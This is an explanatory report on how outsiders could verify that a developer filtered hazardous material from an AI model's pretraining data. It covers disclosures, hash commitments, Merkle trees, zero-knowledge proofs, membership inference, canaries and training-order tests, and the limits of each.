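# Proving that an AI model's training data was filtered: cryptographic and hardware attestation

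## What has to be proved to show that training data was filtered?

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge from the text used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its development. A program feeds the model trillions of tokens of this text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, so that it predicts each next token a little better. Developers therefore clean the text first, removing duplicates, spam and personal details. Some also do hazardous-data filtering, which removes documents that could help a person do grave harm, such as laboratory instructions for making a pathogen more transmissible.

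The usual filter is a program that scores each document using a list of suspicious terms, a trained classifier, or both in turn, and drops the documents that score too high. The pipeline in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), an experiment on keeping knowledge related to biological weapons out of open models, took less than 1% of the computing that went into training. Filtering before training also reduces the need to remove harmful knowledge afterwards. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explained in a 2025 post on its Alignment Science Blog that it can be hard to remove all of this knowledge without damaging a model's other abilities.

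Filtering matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) call it one of the most common safeguards for such models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited it to justify releasing weights. Nobody can recall weights after release, so it may matter a good deal whether the developer's account of its data is true.

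### What developers have said about their filters

OpenAI was most specific about gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in 2025. In the model card, OpenAI wrote that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that the company cut several biology-related datasets by about half.

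Its statements about its flagship models are less detailed. For GPT-5, OpenAI said it used safety classifiers and its Moderation API, a tool for flagging harmful text, to screen out material such as sexual content involving minors. The data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, which mentions personal information but not biology. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure form under the EU's AI Act, gives a little more detail. It puts the text corpus at more than 10 trillion tokens, "curated and filtered for quality and safety", and lists keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers as measures the company may use against illegal content, but it doesn't name a biology filter either.

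Anthropic's 2025 post described an experiment in which a classifier found and removed potentially harmful weapons-related information from pretraining data. The company has published less about how it filters data for its products. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". Readers cannot tell from this whether the experiment's classifier was among them. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences in the training section of the next card, published in November. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on another recent model, describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information, and explicitly leaves filters tailored to individual harms to future training.

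These statements may be true, but none comes with the filter itself, a count of the documents it removed or any means of checking. European rules do not fill this gap. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) examines how the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models handles copyright. It finds that the Code has developers describe their filtering method in their documentation, but that this rests on trust alone and the authorities look further only after someone reports or detects an infringement.

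No major developer is known to have published a cryptographic or hardware proof that it filtered its training data. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, surveyed the tools for such proofs and found no working system that covers the whole path from raw data to a model's output. In particular, they said that current pipelines do not make the step from raw data to training set, where filtering happens, fully verifiable.

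### One claim, five links

Suppose a developer has a training corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the lower bound that OpenAI gave for GPT-6 Astra's training text. The corpus has 10 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. Training takes one million steps, and in each step the program reads 10,000 documents, or 10 million tokens, and updates the weights once. The developer announces that it has removed everything useful for making biological weapons. But the training data contains 100,000 hazardous documents, either because the filter missed them or somebody secretly added them afterwards.

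That is one document in 100,000. An inspector who read 1,000 documents picked at random would have about a 1% chance of finding a hazardous one, and would have to read about 300,000 for a 95% chance. Together the hazardous documents hold 100 million tokens, enough to fill ten of the million training steps. A developer that wanted to hide them could pack them into ten steps or scatter them at random, in which case about one step in ten would contain at least one.

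Even this small amount of hidden data could matter. Maiwald and colleagues cite a filtered language model with 6.9 billion weights that regained the missing knowledge after at most 305 million tokens of fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of texts), which they price at under $100. The hidden documents in the example contain a third as many tokens. The fine-tuning result doesn't show whether they would do as much harm when spread through a whole pretraining run, but a verifier could hardly dismiss them as negligible.

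To show that its announcement is true, the developer has to establish five things:

1. It fixed a particular dataset, and cannot later pass off another one in its place.
2. Every document in that dataset passes the declared filter, meaning the rule or classifier that the developer says it applied.
3. The training run used that dataset and nothing else.
4. The model now in use is the product of that run.
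5. The declared filter removes what matters.

The overall claim can be false even when the proof of one link is flawless. Suppose the developer moves the 100,000 hazardous documents into a separate folder, fixes the rest as its declared dataset, and proves that every document in that dataset passes the filter. If it then trains the model on both the dataset and the folder, the proof is still valid, but the claim that the training data was filtered is false. Data that the developer uses for training but leaves out of the declared dataset is called undeclared data.

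Even if the verifier also gets proof that a training run used only the official dataset, the developer can train a second model on everything and serve that one to customers, or fine-tune the verified model on the folder for an afternoon. If the verifier rules out both, the filter may still have been a list of English keywords that let through all 100,000 documents because they are in other languages. In that case the announcement is false even though nobody lied.

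The risk that a dangerous document passes a filter depends on the filter's rule. Maiwald and colleagues note that the developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and their relatives). A biologist can look up which viruses those are. No similar list exists for texts that would help a person make a weapon, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that whether data is harmful depends on its context.

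The words "and nothing else" raise a different difficulty because they make a negative claim. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) lists the uneven burden of proof for negative claims among the basic difficulties of checking agreements on AI. A developer can produce the data it used, but that doesn't prove it used no other data. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes monitoring large training runs through the chips that perform them, offers one way around this. The developer accounts for enough of its chips' computing that the remainder is too small for a forbidden run.

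The proofs must also be linked. Balan and colleagues require proof that the input to each stage is the output of the stage before, so a proof about filtering and a proof about training must refer to the same dataset. Without that link, the proof of training is worth little. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification of training "hollow without credible claims about the data."

### The tools

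Work on this problem borrows two roles from cryptography. The prover is the developer, who makes the claim. The verifier is whoever checks it: a regulator, an auditor, another state or the public.

Most of the tools start from a hash function, which turns any file into a short value, commonly 32 bytes long. Changing one letter of the file changes the value completely, and nobody knows how to find two files with the same value. A commitment uses this to fix data without showing it. Balan and colleagues say that a commitment must reveal nothing about the data (hiding) and that the prover must be unable to open it later to something different (binding). If a developer publishes a commitment in March and opens it in June, the verifier will know that the data has not changed. With a tree of hashes, one value can cover all 10 billion documents.

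A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. It shows who issued a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the statement is true. If the developer signs the sentence "we removed all hazardous documents", the verifier can hold the developer responsible if the claim is false, but can't tell from the signature whether the documents were removed.

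A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else. An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement. A dishonest prover cannot get a false statement accepted, except with a small, stated probability, and this property is called soundness. Because a hash is so short, countless possible datasets share any given value, even though nobody can find two of them. A clean dataset with the right hash therefore almost certainly exists, whether or not the developer has it, so the developer has to prove that it knows such a dataset. Balan and colleagues distinguish this stronger kind of proof as a proof of knowledge.

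The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system, ZkAudit, that combines these pieces. The developer commits to its dataset and final weights, and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can then request the result of a computation they choose on the committed dataset and weights, such as a count of the documents that fail a given filter.

A developer could also run its filter in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor where even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter the running code. Through remote attestation, the processor signs a record of the code it has loaded, using a key that the manufacturer built in. The developer could then give the signed record to the verifier. Checking the signature takes almost no work, but the verifier has to trust the manufacturer, and to trust that nobody has broken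 into the chip or extracted the key.

### Careless developers, covert cheats and rival states

How much proof is needed depends on what the verifier is worried about. The mildest case is a developer that is honest but careless. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports a lapse of roughly this sort. Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Those classifiers screen conversations, not training data, but a training filter could fail in much the same way if part of the corpus never went through it and nobody noticed. An honest developer wants to find the mistake as much as the verifier does, and good records with an outside audit would probably catch it.

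Shavit's design assumes a less friendly prover, which cryptographers call a covert adversary. It may gain from breaking the rule, but it will break it only if it can still appear compliant. Checks don't have to catch such a prover every time. If the penalty for getting caught is a hundred times what a company gains by cheating, even a one-in-fifty chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable on average. Checking a small random sample of a training run can therefore be worthwhile, provided that a regulator can impose the penalty.

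A rival state is harder to deal with. Shavit assumes that states also want to look compliant, and cites Russia's acceptance of random American inspections of its missiles under the START treaties. But he wants the checks to withstand government hackers who may attack the software, hardware or supply chain. Attestation looks weaker here, because a state may suspect that its rival can obtain the chip maker's keys, or that the chip maker answers to the rival. States are also reluctant to be open. Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security, in which the openness that would demonstrate compliance is believed to make a state less safe.

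### Publishing everything

A developer could prove much of this with hardly any cryptography by publishing the whole corpus, the order in which the training program read it, the code, the settings and the weights. Anyone could then run the declared filter, or a better one, over the data, and experts could search for what the filter had missed. A verifier with enough money could repeat the training and compare the results to check that this data and no other produced the model.

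*Training Witnesses* (2026), a proposal for tamper-evident records of training, calls a release roughly like this "open training" and contrasts it with two narrower kinds. An open-weight release includes the model's weights and architecture but not its training data. With API access, customers send requests to a model on the developer's own machines and see only its answers. Even open training is not enough in practice to show that data was filtered, because the developer may have used data it did not publish, and few verifiers could afford to repeat a large run. The proposal therefore adds a chained record of the training run, which a verifier can use to check whether a given document was included or left out.

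Most developers of leading models publish nothing close to this. Stella Biderman, who leads the non-profit research group EleutherAI, told Fortune (2025) that companies keep their pretraining secret for competitive reasons and because they worry about copyright. OpenAI's listed sources for GPT-6 Astra suggest further obstacles, since they include partners' non-public archives, third parties' private datasets and, subject to privacy settings, users' conversations with ChatGPT.

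Even a developer with no secrets to keep has a reason not to publish a corpus that was filtered for hazardous material. The published corpus would contain whatever the filter missed, and in the example, anyone with a better filter could pick out the 100,000 dangerous documents.

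## Can outsiders tell from the model alone that documents were left out?

A developer that keeps its data private may still release the model or let customers query it. Training leaves traces in a model, because each step makes the text used in that step slightly more probable. Researchers have used these traces to show that a developer trained on a particular collection of documents, but a lack of traces is much weaker evidence that the developer left documents out.

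### How membership inference works

Membership inference means estimating from a model's behaviour whether a given document was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, studied it as a threat to privacy, for example to patients whose hospital records a developer had used. Researchers call documents in the training data members and all others non-members. A typical test on a language model goes like this:

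1. The tester runs the document through the model and notes the probability that the model gives to each token, given the tokens before it. The score S is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities. Members tend to score higher.
2. The tester calibrates the score. A software licence scores high on almost any model because its wording is so predictable. The tester therefore scores the same document on a reference model, trained without it, and takes the difference: R = S(model) − S(reference).
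3. The tester picks a threshold and flags the document as a member if R is above it.
4. The tester tries the procedure on documents whose status is already known. The true positive rate is the share of members that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags.

A lower threshold raises both rates. Researchers compare tests across all thresholds using the AUC, which is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect.

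Suppose that a test flags 5% of members and 1% of non-members. A verifier thinks it equally likely that a certain hazardous document was or wasn't in the training data, and the test returns "not flagged". The probability that the document was in the data is now

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.49.

The verifier has learned almost nothing from the negative result. A positive result would have been fairly good evidence that the document was in the training data, raising the probability from 50% to 83%. To lower the probability from 50% to 5% with the same false positive rate, a test would have to catch about 95% of the documents that were in the training data.

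### How well the tests do on single documents

Some early results looked much better than this, partly because of how researchers chose their test sets. One popular benchmark, WikiMIA, took its members from older Wikipedia articles and its non-members from articles written after the model's training data was collected. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) checked a leading test on Pythia, a family of open models whose training data, the Pile, is public. The test had an AUC of nearly 0.7 on WikiMIA, but only about 0.5 when members and non-members came from the same collection of Wikipedia articles. The AUC was still 0.7 when the supposed members were replaced with older articles that the developers had held out of training, so the test was distinguishing old articles from new ones, not members from non-members.

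In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that avoids this problem by matching members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. They ran 18 tests on OLMo 2, a family of open models with published training data. The best tests had an average AUC of 0.68. When they deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42.

LiRA, a stronger attack that takes more compute than these tests, has also had limited success. It looks at how a document's score varies across many reference models, some trained with the document and some without it. To try it at scale, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights. Each model got a random half of a fixed pool of web documents,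 and each attack used 128 reference models. When the models went through their data once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. It reached 0.797 for a smaller model that went through its data ten times. For many documents, changing the random order of the training data could flip the verdict. A verifier probably couldn't afford to train 128 reference models the size of a leading commercial model.

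*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-controlled experiment so far. The researchers reran the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for the 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model in the official order, with some of the text replaced. The replacements came from 7,814 pairs of documents, matched on source, length and how predictable they were to the original model. A coin flip decided which document in each pair went in. The official model, trained on the same data apart from the replaced text, served as the reference, and it was a closer reference than any real verifier would have.

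When a document was new to the model and appeared once in training, training made each of its tokens about 2% more probable on average, compared with its held-out partner. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. But a verifier with a single suspicious document has no partner to compare it with, and the gains varied widely between documents. With one threshold for all documents, the test detected 3.8% of the documents that had been trained on, at a 1% false positive rate, and a refined score raised this to 8.8%. Without a reference model, no test detected more than 1.6%.

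With a separate threshold for each source, the basic test caught 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, but only 5.5% of scientific papers from arXiv. The arXiv result is probably the better guide to how well the test would work for a filter on weapons-related biology. Both results come from one small model. Larger models may retain more, although Shi and colleagues found that average scores improved only up to 13 billion weights and were about level at 32 billion.

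Even when a test flags a document, that doesn't prove the model was trained on it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* that nobody outside the company can put a limit on the false positive rate, which is how often a model trained without the document would still give it such a high score. To measure that rate, the accuser would have to know the rest of the training data and retrain the model many times. Testing other documents known to be absent isn't a reliable substitute, because the model may treat them differently for reasons unrelated to training.

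### Pooling many documents

Dataset inference tests whether a developer trained on a collection of documents by pooling the weak signals from all of them. Pooling helps for the same reason that a thousand tosses may reveal a slightly biased coin when one toss won't.

In the version by Maini and colleagues, an author who suspects a developer of training on their work provides two sets of texts: the suspect texts, such as published book chapters, and comparable texts the developer could not have had, such as unpublished drafts. The tester splits both sets in half and computes 52 membership scores for every text in the first halves. The tester then fits a linear model to find which scores best separate the two sets, applies it to the second halves, and tests statistically whether the two sets' average results differ by more than chance would explain.

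Maini and colleagues tried this on Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights. The method distinguished training data from held-out data in all 20 parts of the Pile, using 1,000 texts of each kind. The p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least that large if the developer had not trained on the texts, was always below 0.1 and often far lower. The researchers got no false alarms when they compared two held-out sets.

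Banaei and colleagues needed even fewer documents. With their near-perfect reference, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that a collection was in the training data. With a reference that an outsider could download, the model as it stood before the final stage, they needed 87 pairs for the same chance. After the official fine-tuning that turned the model into a chatbot, 89% of the average effect remained.

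These tests need comparable documents that are known to be absent from the training data. Training on some arXiv papers made other arXiv papers, which Banaei and colleagues had never inserted, about 4% more probable per token, a larger gain than the 2% or so that a paper got from being inserted itself. When they compared 13 of the papers they had never inserted with StackExchange posts, in over 99.9% of trials the test wrongly found that the papers were in the training data. Adding more documents doesn't help, because they all share the same error.

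To test a filtering claim this way, a verifier would need hazardous documents that the developer might have used and similar ones that it could not have used. A government might have unpublished laboratory reports that could serve as the second set. But finding no difference between the two sets would not show that the filter worked, because the developer may have used only some of the suspect documents. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) proposes a method that needs only a model's text output, but it excludes cases where the developer trained on less than half of the suspect set.

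The 5% and 1% test from above shows why partial use is hard to detect. Suppose a verifier runs it on 1,000 hazardous documents. The test should flag about 10 if none were in the training data, and about 50 if all were. If the filter missed 100 of them, the test should flag about 14. It could easily flag that many by chance with a perfect filter, so the flawed filter would probably pass.

### Paraphrases and second-hand facts

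Hazardous-data filtering is meant to keep knowledge out of a model, but membership inference mostly detects wording. A developer could have a language model rewrite hazardous papers and train on the rewritten versions. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) found that tests which worked on unmodified text did much worse when the developer had trained on paraphrases. Smaller changes also weaken the tests. When Banaei and colleagues trained on the LaTeX source of papers and tested for the same papers as text taken from PDF files, only about a third of the effect remained.

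Near-copies cause the opposite error. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026), a model's training data contained close variants of a document but not the document itself, and the test wrongly flagged the document 88% of the time. When the variants were paraphrases that shared few word sequences with the document, the rate was 10%, about what the test was set to allow for documents with no variants in the data. So if a developer removes a paper but misses a lightly edited copy, the test may wrongly indicate that the model was trained on the original. If the developer trains on a thorough paraphrase instead, the test usually won't flag the paper.

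A model can also learn the content of a document from other sources. Zhang and colleagues imagine a developer that removes every excerpt of the Harry Potter books. Its model would still assign the books' text a higher probability with the name "Harry Potter" than with an invented name, because Wikipedia pages, reviews and fan sites often use that name. Similarly, a review article or a lecture transcript could teach a model the main finding of a paper that the filter had removed. The statement "this paper was not in the training data" would be true but of little use to someone worried about the model's hazardous knowledge. Tests of that knowledge address the worry more directly, although they measure the filter's effect and don't show which data the developer used.

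Zhang and colleagues do accept one kind of direct evidence. If a model reproduces a long, unpredictable passage word for word, its developer almost certainly trained on that passage. The passage has to be unpredictable because models can complete some texts they have never been trained on. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples that models still completed after matching passages were filtered out of the training data, including a numbered list of American presidents with their terms of office. When *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on OLMo 2, many of the memorised texts were licences and other boilerplate.

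A model's failure to reproduce a passage is only weak evidence that the passage was left out of its training data. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 documents that their attack had flagged most strongly as training data, and 713 of them had been in it. Even for the easiest of these to extract, a tester would have needed about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of success.

### TranScope

*TRANSCOPE* (Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues, 2026) looks for traces in the hardware instead of the model's output. The researchers run a model on a processor they control and read the processor's performance counters, which record events such as cache misses. The method can therefore work on models whose probabilities are hidden, if the tester can run them. The paper reports 98% accuracy in telling familiar from unfamiliar text, and Intel has reproduced the results.

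The signal comes from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens and numbers each one. A token's number determines where its entry sits in memory. Common words tend to have low numbers that lie close together, so their entries are near one another. Rare words have scattered numbers and cause more slow lookups. In one of the paper's illustrations, "China" is token 2,859 and "virus" is 3,142, while "Kyiv" is 27,631.

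Observing which entries the processor looks up can't show whether a filter removed a particular document. If two models share a tokenizer, the processor looks up the same entries in the same places for the same document, even if one model was trained on filtered data and the other on everything. If the developer built the tokenizer from the unfiltered data, a hazardous paper could look familiar even though the model was never trained on it.

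The experiments do not test for missing documents either. They compare film reviews with random strings of tokens, medical research records with emails from the energy company Enron, and New York Times articles from before and after a model's training cutoff. The last comparison has the same flaw as WikiMIA, since newer articles differ in subject and vocabulary. Accuracy also does not always improve with model size. In the comparison of reviews with random tokens, it fell from 100% for a GPT-2 model with 355 million weights to 82% for one with 1.5 billion. TranScope may be useful for detecting unfamiliar text, but for now it adds little to verifying that data was filtered.

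### Planted marker documents

A verifier who can act before training can plant canaries, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. Canaries are random strings that nobody would have a reason to repeat. A news site could hide a random nine-digit number in the code of an article. After the model's release, the site would rank all the possible numbers by the probability the model assigns to them. If the developer did not train on the article, the real number is no more likely than any other to rank near the top. Its chance of ranking in the top k of N possible numbers is then at most k/N, so treating a place in the top 1% as evidence of training has a false positive rate of at most 1%. This solves the problem that Zhang and colleagues found in ordinary membership inference, and the verifier doesn't need to retrain anything.

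A regulator could attach such markers to texts that the declared filter should reject and put them where the developer's web crawler will find them. The texts can be harmless, as long as they contain what the filter screens for. If the model later favours the real markers, the filter either did not run on those texts or failed to catch them.

If the model doesn't favour the markers, the result is again harder to interpret. The crawler may have missed the pages, another cleaning step may have removed the markers, or the model may have retained too little from text that appeared only once. Repeating the text would help with the last problem. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the share of arXiv papers detected at a 1% false positive rate rose from 6% with one copy to 41% with four and 79% with eight, though these figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level.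 At a 79% detection rate, a "not flagged" result would be real evidence that the documents were left out, lowering a 50% prior probability that they were used to about 18%. But developers routinely remove duplicates, so the regulator would have to make the copies different enough to survive, which would weaken the test somewhat.

Zhang and colleagues also discuss watermarks, which are subtle statistical patterns in word choice that a model can pick up in training. These are detectable when as little as 5% of the training text carries them. In the 10-trillion-token example, the hazardous documents make up 0.001% of the text, so a watermark in them would probably be far too faint to detect.

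Markers also let the verifier check only for the texts that carry them. A developer that trained on private copies of hazardous papers, collected before the regulator planted any markers, would pass this test.

### Traces of training order

One method has exposed a wrong description of a model's training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which relies on models' tendency to retain more of what came late in training. The tester takes a list of training texts in the order the developer used them, measures how probable the model finds each one, and checks whether later texts tend to score higher. The correlation is tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but it can be clearly detected over many thousands of texts. Developers usually shuffle their data at random, so the tester can calculate exactly how likely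 such a correlation is by chance.

Kuditipudi and colleagues designed the test to show that one model descends from another, and it worked on most of the more than 40 fine-tuned models they tried. They also tested a Pythia model that, according to its documentation, was trained on a version of the Pile with duplicates removed. The model's probabilities instead followed the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. Removing duplicates is a kind of filtering, so this check is close to what a verifier of hazardous-data filtering would want to do. The check was possible because the researchers had both versions of the data and the order of training.

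Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer with private data could disclose the training order of just one part of it, such as its Wikipedia articles. A match would be strong evidence that the model came from a run that used those articles in that order. It would not show that the run used nothing else, because hazardous documents could be mixed in among the articles without changing the articles' order.

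A dishonest developer could also cheat by measuring the probability its finished model assigns to each document, sorting a clean dataset by those probabilities, and presenting the result as the training order. The calculation of chance holds only if the order was random and the developer could not choose it afterwards, so the verifier would need proof that the developer fixed the ordered list before training began.

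## What does a hash commitment to the training data prove?

A developer can commit to a list of documents, and their order, by publishing one short value. The usual method is a Merkle tree. A program hashes every document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value is left, the Merkle root. Once the root is public, the developer can show a verifier any document and prove that it was on the list, without showing the others.

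### A tree over four documents

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define the tree exactly. They wrote the specification for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, but the tree works for any data. Let H be the hash function, and let ‖ mean joining two strings end to end. For four documents d0, d1, d2 and d3, the program computes:

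- four leaves: h0 = H(0 ‖ d0), h1 = H(0 ‖ d1), h2 = H(0 ‖ d2), h3 = H(0 ‖ d3)
- two pairs: left = H(1 ‖ h0 ‖ h1), right = H(1 ‖ h2 ‖ h3)
- the root: H(1 ‖ left ‖ right)

The leading byte, 0 or 1, marks whether the hash covers a document or a pair of hashes. Without it, a developer could present the string h0 ‖ h1 as a document and claim that the same root covered two documents instead of four.

The developer opens d2 by giving the verifier the document and two sibling hashes, h3 and left. The verifier hashes d2 to get h2, combines h2 with h3 to get right, combines left with right, and compares the result with the published root. If they match, d2 was the third document on the list, because the developer could fake a match only by finding two inputs with the same hash. Cryptographers call this an inclusion proof.

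Doubling the number of documents adds only one hash to the proof. For the example corpus of 10 billion documents, a proof needs at most 34 sibling hashes, or about 1,100 bytes. Changing a comma in any document changes the root.

The sibling hashes don't reveal the text behind them, but the verifier can use them to confirm a guess. If it suspects that d3 is a certain published paper, it can hash the paper and compare the result with h3. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each document before hashing it, and revealing the number only for the documents it opens.

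A leaf can also cover facts about a document. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, each leaf includes the document's source, its licence and a hash that records how the developer processed it. The root stops the developer from changing these labels later, but it doesn't prove that they are true.

An honest developer can use the root to detect changes to its own dataset. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes a pipeline for sound data in which the training program checks the root before loading anything and stops if the data doesn't match. This would catch an employee who added files after the filter had run, provided the developer was willing to run the check.

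### Why the date matters

A root is evidence of when the developer chose the data only after someone else has recorded it. The developer can send it to an append-only log, a public list that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. In the system that Laurie and colleagues describe, the log returns a signed timestamp, promising to add the entry within a fixed delay. The log is itself a Merkle tree, and anyone can ask for a short proof that today's version contains everything in yesterday's. A dishonest operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, so Laurie and colleagues say users must treat each log as a trusted third party. Sending the root to several logs with separate owners would reduce this risk.

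The developer has to commit before training, because otherwise it could change the dataset afterwards. It could fit the dataset to the finished model, for instance by sorting clean documents to imitate a training order, or drop embarrassing documents when it hears an audit is coming. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking training runs, therefore fixes the roots of both the dataset and the initial model before training starts.

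A timestamp proves that the root existed by a certain date, but not that training began later. To prove that as well, the verifier could publish a random number after the log records the root, and require the developer to shuffle the data with it. A run that followed the resulting order could not have started before the number was published, but the verifier would still have to check that the run followed that order.

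The log entry also has to name the training run. Otherwise, a developer could log 50 roots for 50 versions of its dataset and later open whichever one would satisfy the auditor. *Training Witnesses* guards against a similar trick by using a random number that is valid for only one attempt at a training run. If the developer abandons the attempt, the verifier counts it as a failure.

The auditor should choose which documents to open only after the developer has committed. In *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, Berghoff (2020) makes the same point about samples of training steps, because a cheat who knew the sample in advance could hide changes in the other steps without risk.

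The sample should depend on both the root and a random number that the verifier reveals after the log has recorded the root. If it depended on the root alone, nobody would have to trust the auditor to choose at random, but a developer could keep changing the root until it got a sample that didn't expose it. Altering one unimportant document changes the root, and therefore the sample, and requires computing only about 35 hashes. If each sample had a 99% chance of exposing the developer, it would need about 100 tries on average, which would take well under a second.

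### Proving that a document is absent

A verifier checking a filter mostly wants to know that certain documents are not in the dataset. The developer would have to open an entire unsorted list to prove this, but can give a short non-inclusion proof if the list is sorted. Suppose the verifier asks about a text that begins with "Ferret", and the developer opens two neighbouring leaves that begin with "Fern" and "Ferry". The text would have to lie between them, so it isn't on the list.

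This proof reveals two other documents, which may be private. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, propose a way round this with a zero-knowledge set, which lets a developer prove that a document is or isn't in the set while revealing almost nothing else. It works as follows:

1. The developer creates a secret key for a verifiable random function. The function turns each document into a position in the tree that looks random, and the key's owner can prove that it calculated the position correctly.
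2. At each document's position, the developer stores a hash of the document and a fresh random number.
3. The developer publishes the root and the public key.
4. The verifier names a document. The developer computes where it belongs, proves that this is the right place, and opens that part of the tree to show whether anything is stored there.

The neighbouring entries are hashes at random-looking positions, so the verifier learns nothing useful from them.

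The method takes little computing time. Meiklejohn and colleagues timed it with Parakeet, software developed for WhatsApp. Building a commitment to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and proving or checking one answer took tens of microseconds. A developer could answer questions about a watch list of 100,000 known hazardous papers in a few seconds. The researchers didn't go beyond 100 million entries because they kept the tree in memory, but they think disk storage would allow billions or tens of billions. At the measured rate, 10 billion documents would take about two hours and 40 minutes, though using disk would probably take longer.

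The verifier has to tell the developer which document it is asking about. A government may not want to hand over a secret laboratory report to find out whether the developer had it. If the developer builds the set from hashes of documents, the government can send only the report's hash.

A dishonest developer could also put a hazardous paper in the wrong place. It could then truthfully show that the right place was empty, but a training program that read every entry would still read the paper. Meiklejohn and colleagues warn that the proofs are meaningful only if the developer computed the commitment correctly. A verifier could open random entries to check their placement, but it would probably miss the misplaced ones if there were only a few.

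The tree for non-inclusion proofs also doesn't record the training order, because each document's position depends on its contents. To commit to the order as well, a developer needs a second tree and has to show that both trees contain the same documents.

### When one character differs

These proofs apply only to exact copies. If the dataset contains a hazardous paper with one extra space, the developer can still validly prove that the original is absent. This can happen even if the developer is honest, because copies of the same paper from different websites rarely match character for character.

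Normalisation removes the most trivial differences before hashing. A program might convert all text to lower case, replace each run of spaces with a single space, and delete punctuation and page numbers, but a misspelt word would still change the hash. The developer and the verifier must use the same program.

*Training Witnesses* matches fragments instead of whole documents. A program slides a window over the text and computes a fingerprint of the tokens inside it. For a window of L tokens numbered t1 to tL, the fingerprint is

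F = (t1·a^(L−1) + t2·a^(L−2) + … + tL) mod p,

where a is a fixed number and p is a large prime. When the window moves along by one token, the program can update the fingerprint with a few operations. The method adds an ordinary cryptographic hash of the data to make the record binding, because fingerprints of this kind are easy to forge.

The example code uses a window of 32 tokens, so a document of 1,000 tokens has 969 fingerprints. Changing one token alters at most 32 of them, so a lightly edited copy would still produce hundreds of matches. But changing every 32nd token, 31 changes in all, would leave no match. Rephrasing the document with a language model would probably have the same effect.

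The fingerprints would also fill almost 80 terabytes, twice as much as the text, because the example corpus would have nearly 10 trillion of them at eight bytes each. The public website for *Training Witnesses* compresses its hashes into a Bloom filter, a table that sometimes reports a match by mistake but never misses a real one. If the developer published the fingerprints, anyone could test whether the corpus contained a passage they owned, so a developer worried about copyright claims might not agree to publish them.

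Fuzzy hashing gives similar documents similar values. Developers already use one common method, MinHash, to find near-duplicates. It computes a set of numbers from a document's short word sequences. The chance that two documents agree on any one number equals the share of their combined sequences that both contain. Suppose the program computes 100 numbers, arranges them in 20 groups of five, and counts two documents as a match if they agree on a whole group. Two documents that share 80% of their sequences will match more than 99.9% of the time, and two that share 30% will match about 5% of the time. Each group is an exact value, so the developer can put the training documents' groups in a sorted tree and prove that all 20 of another document's groups are absent.

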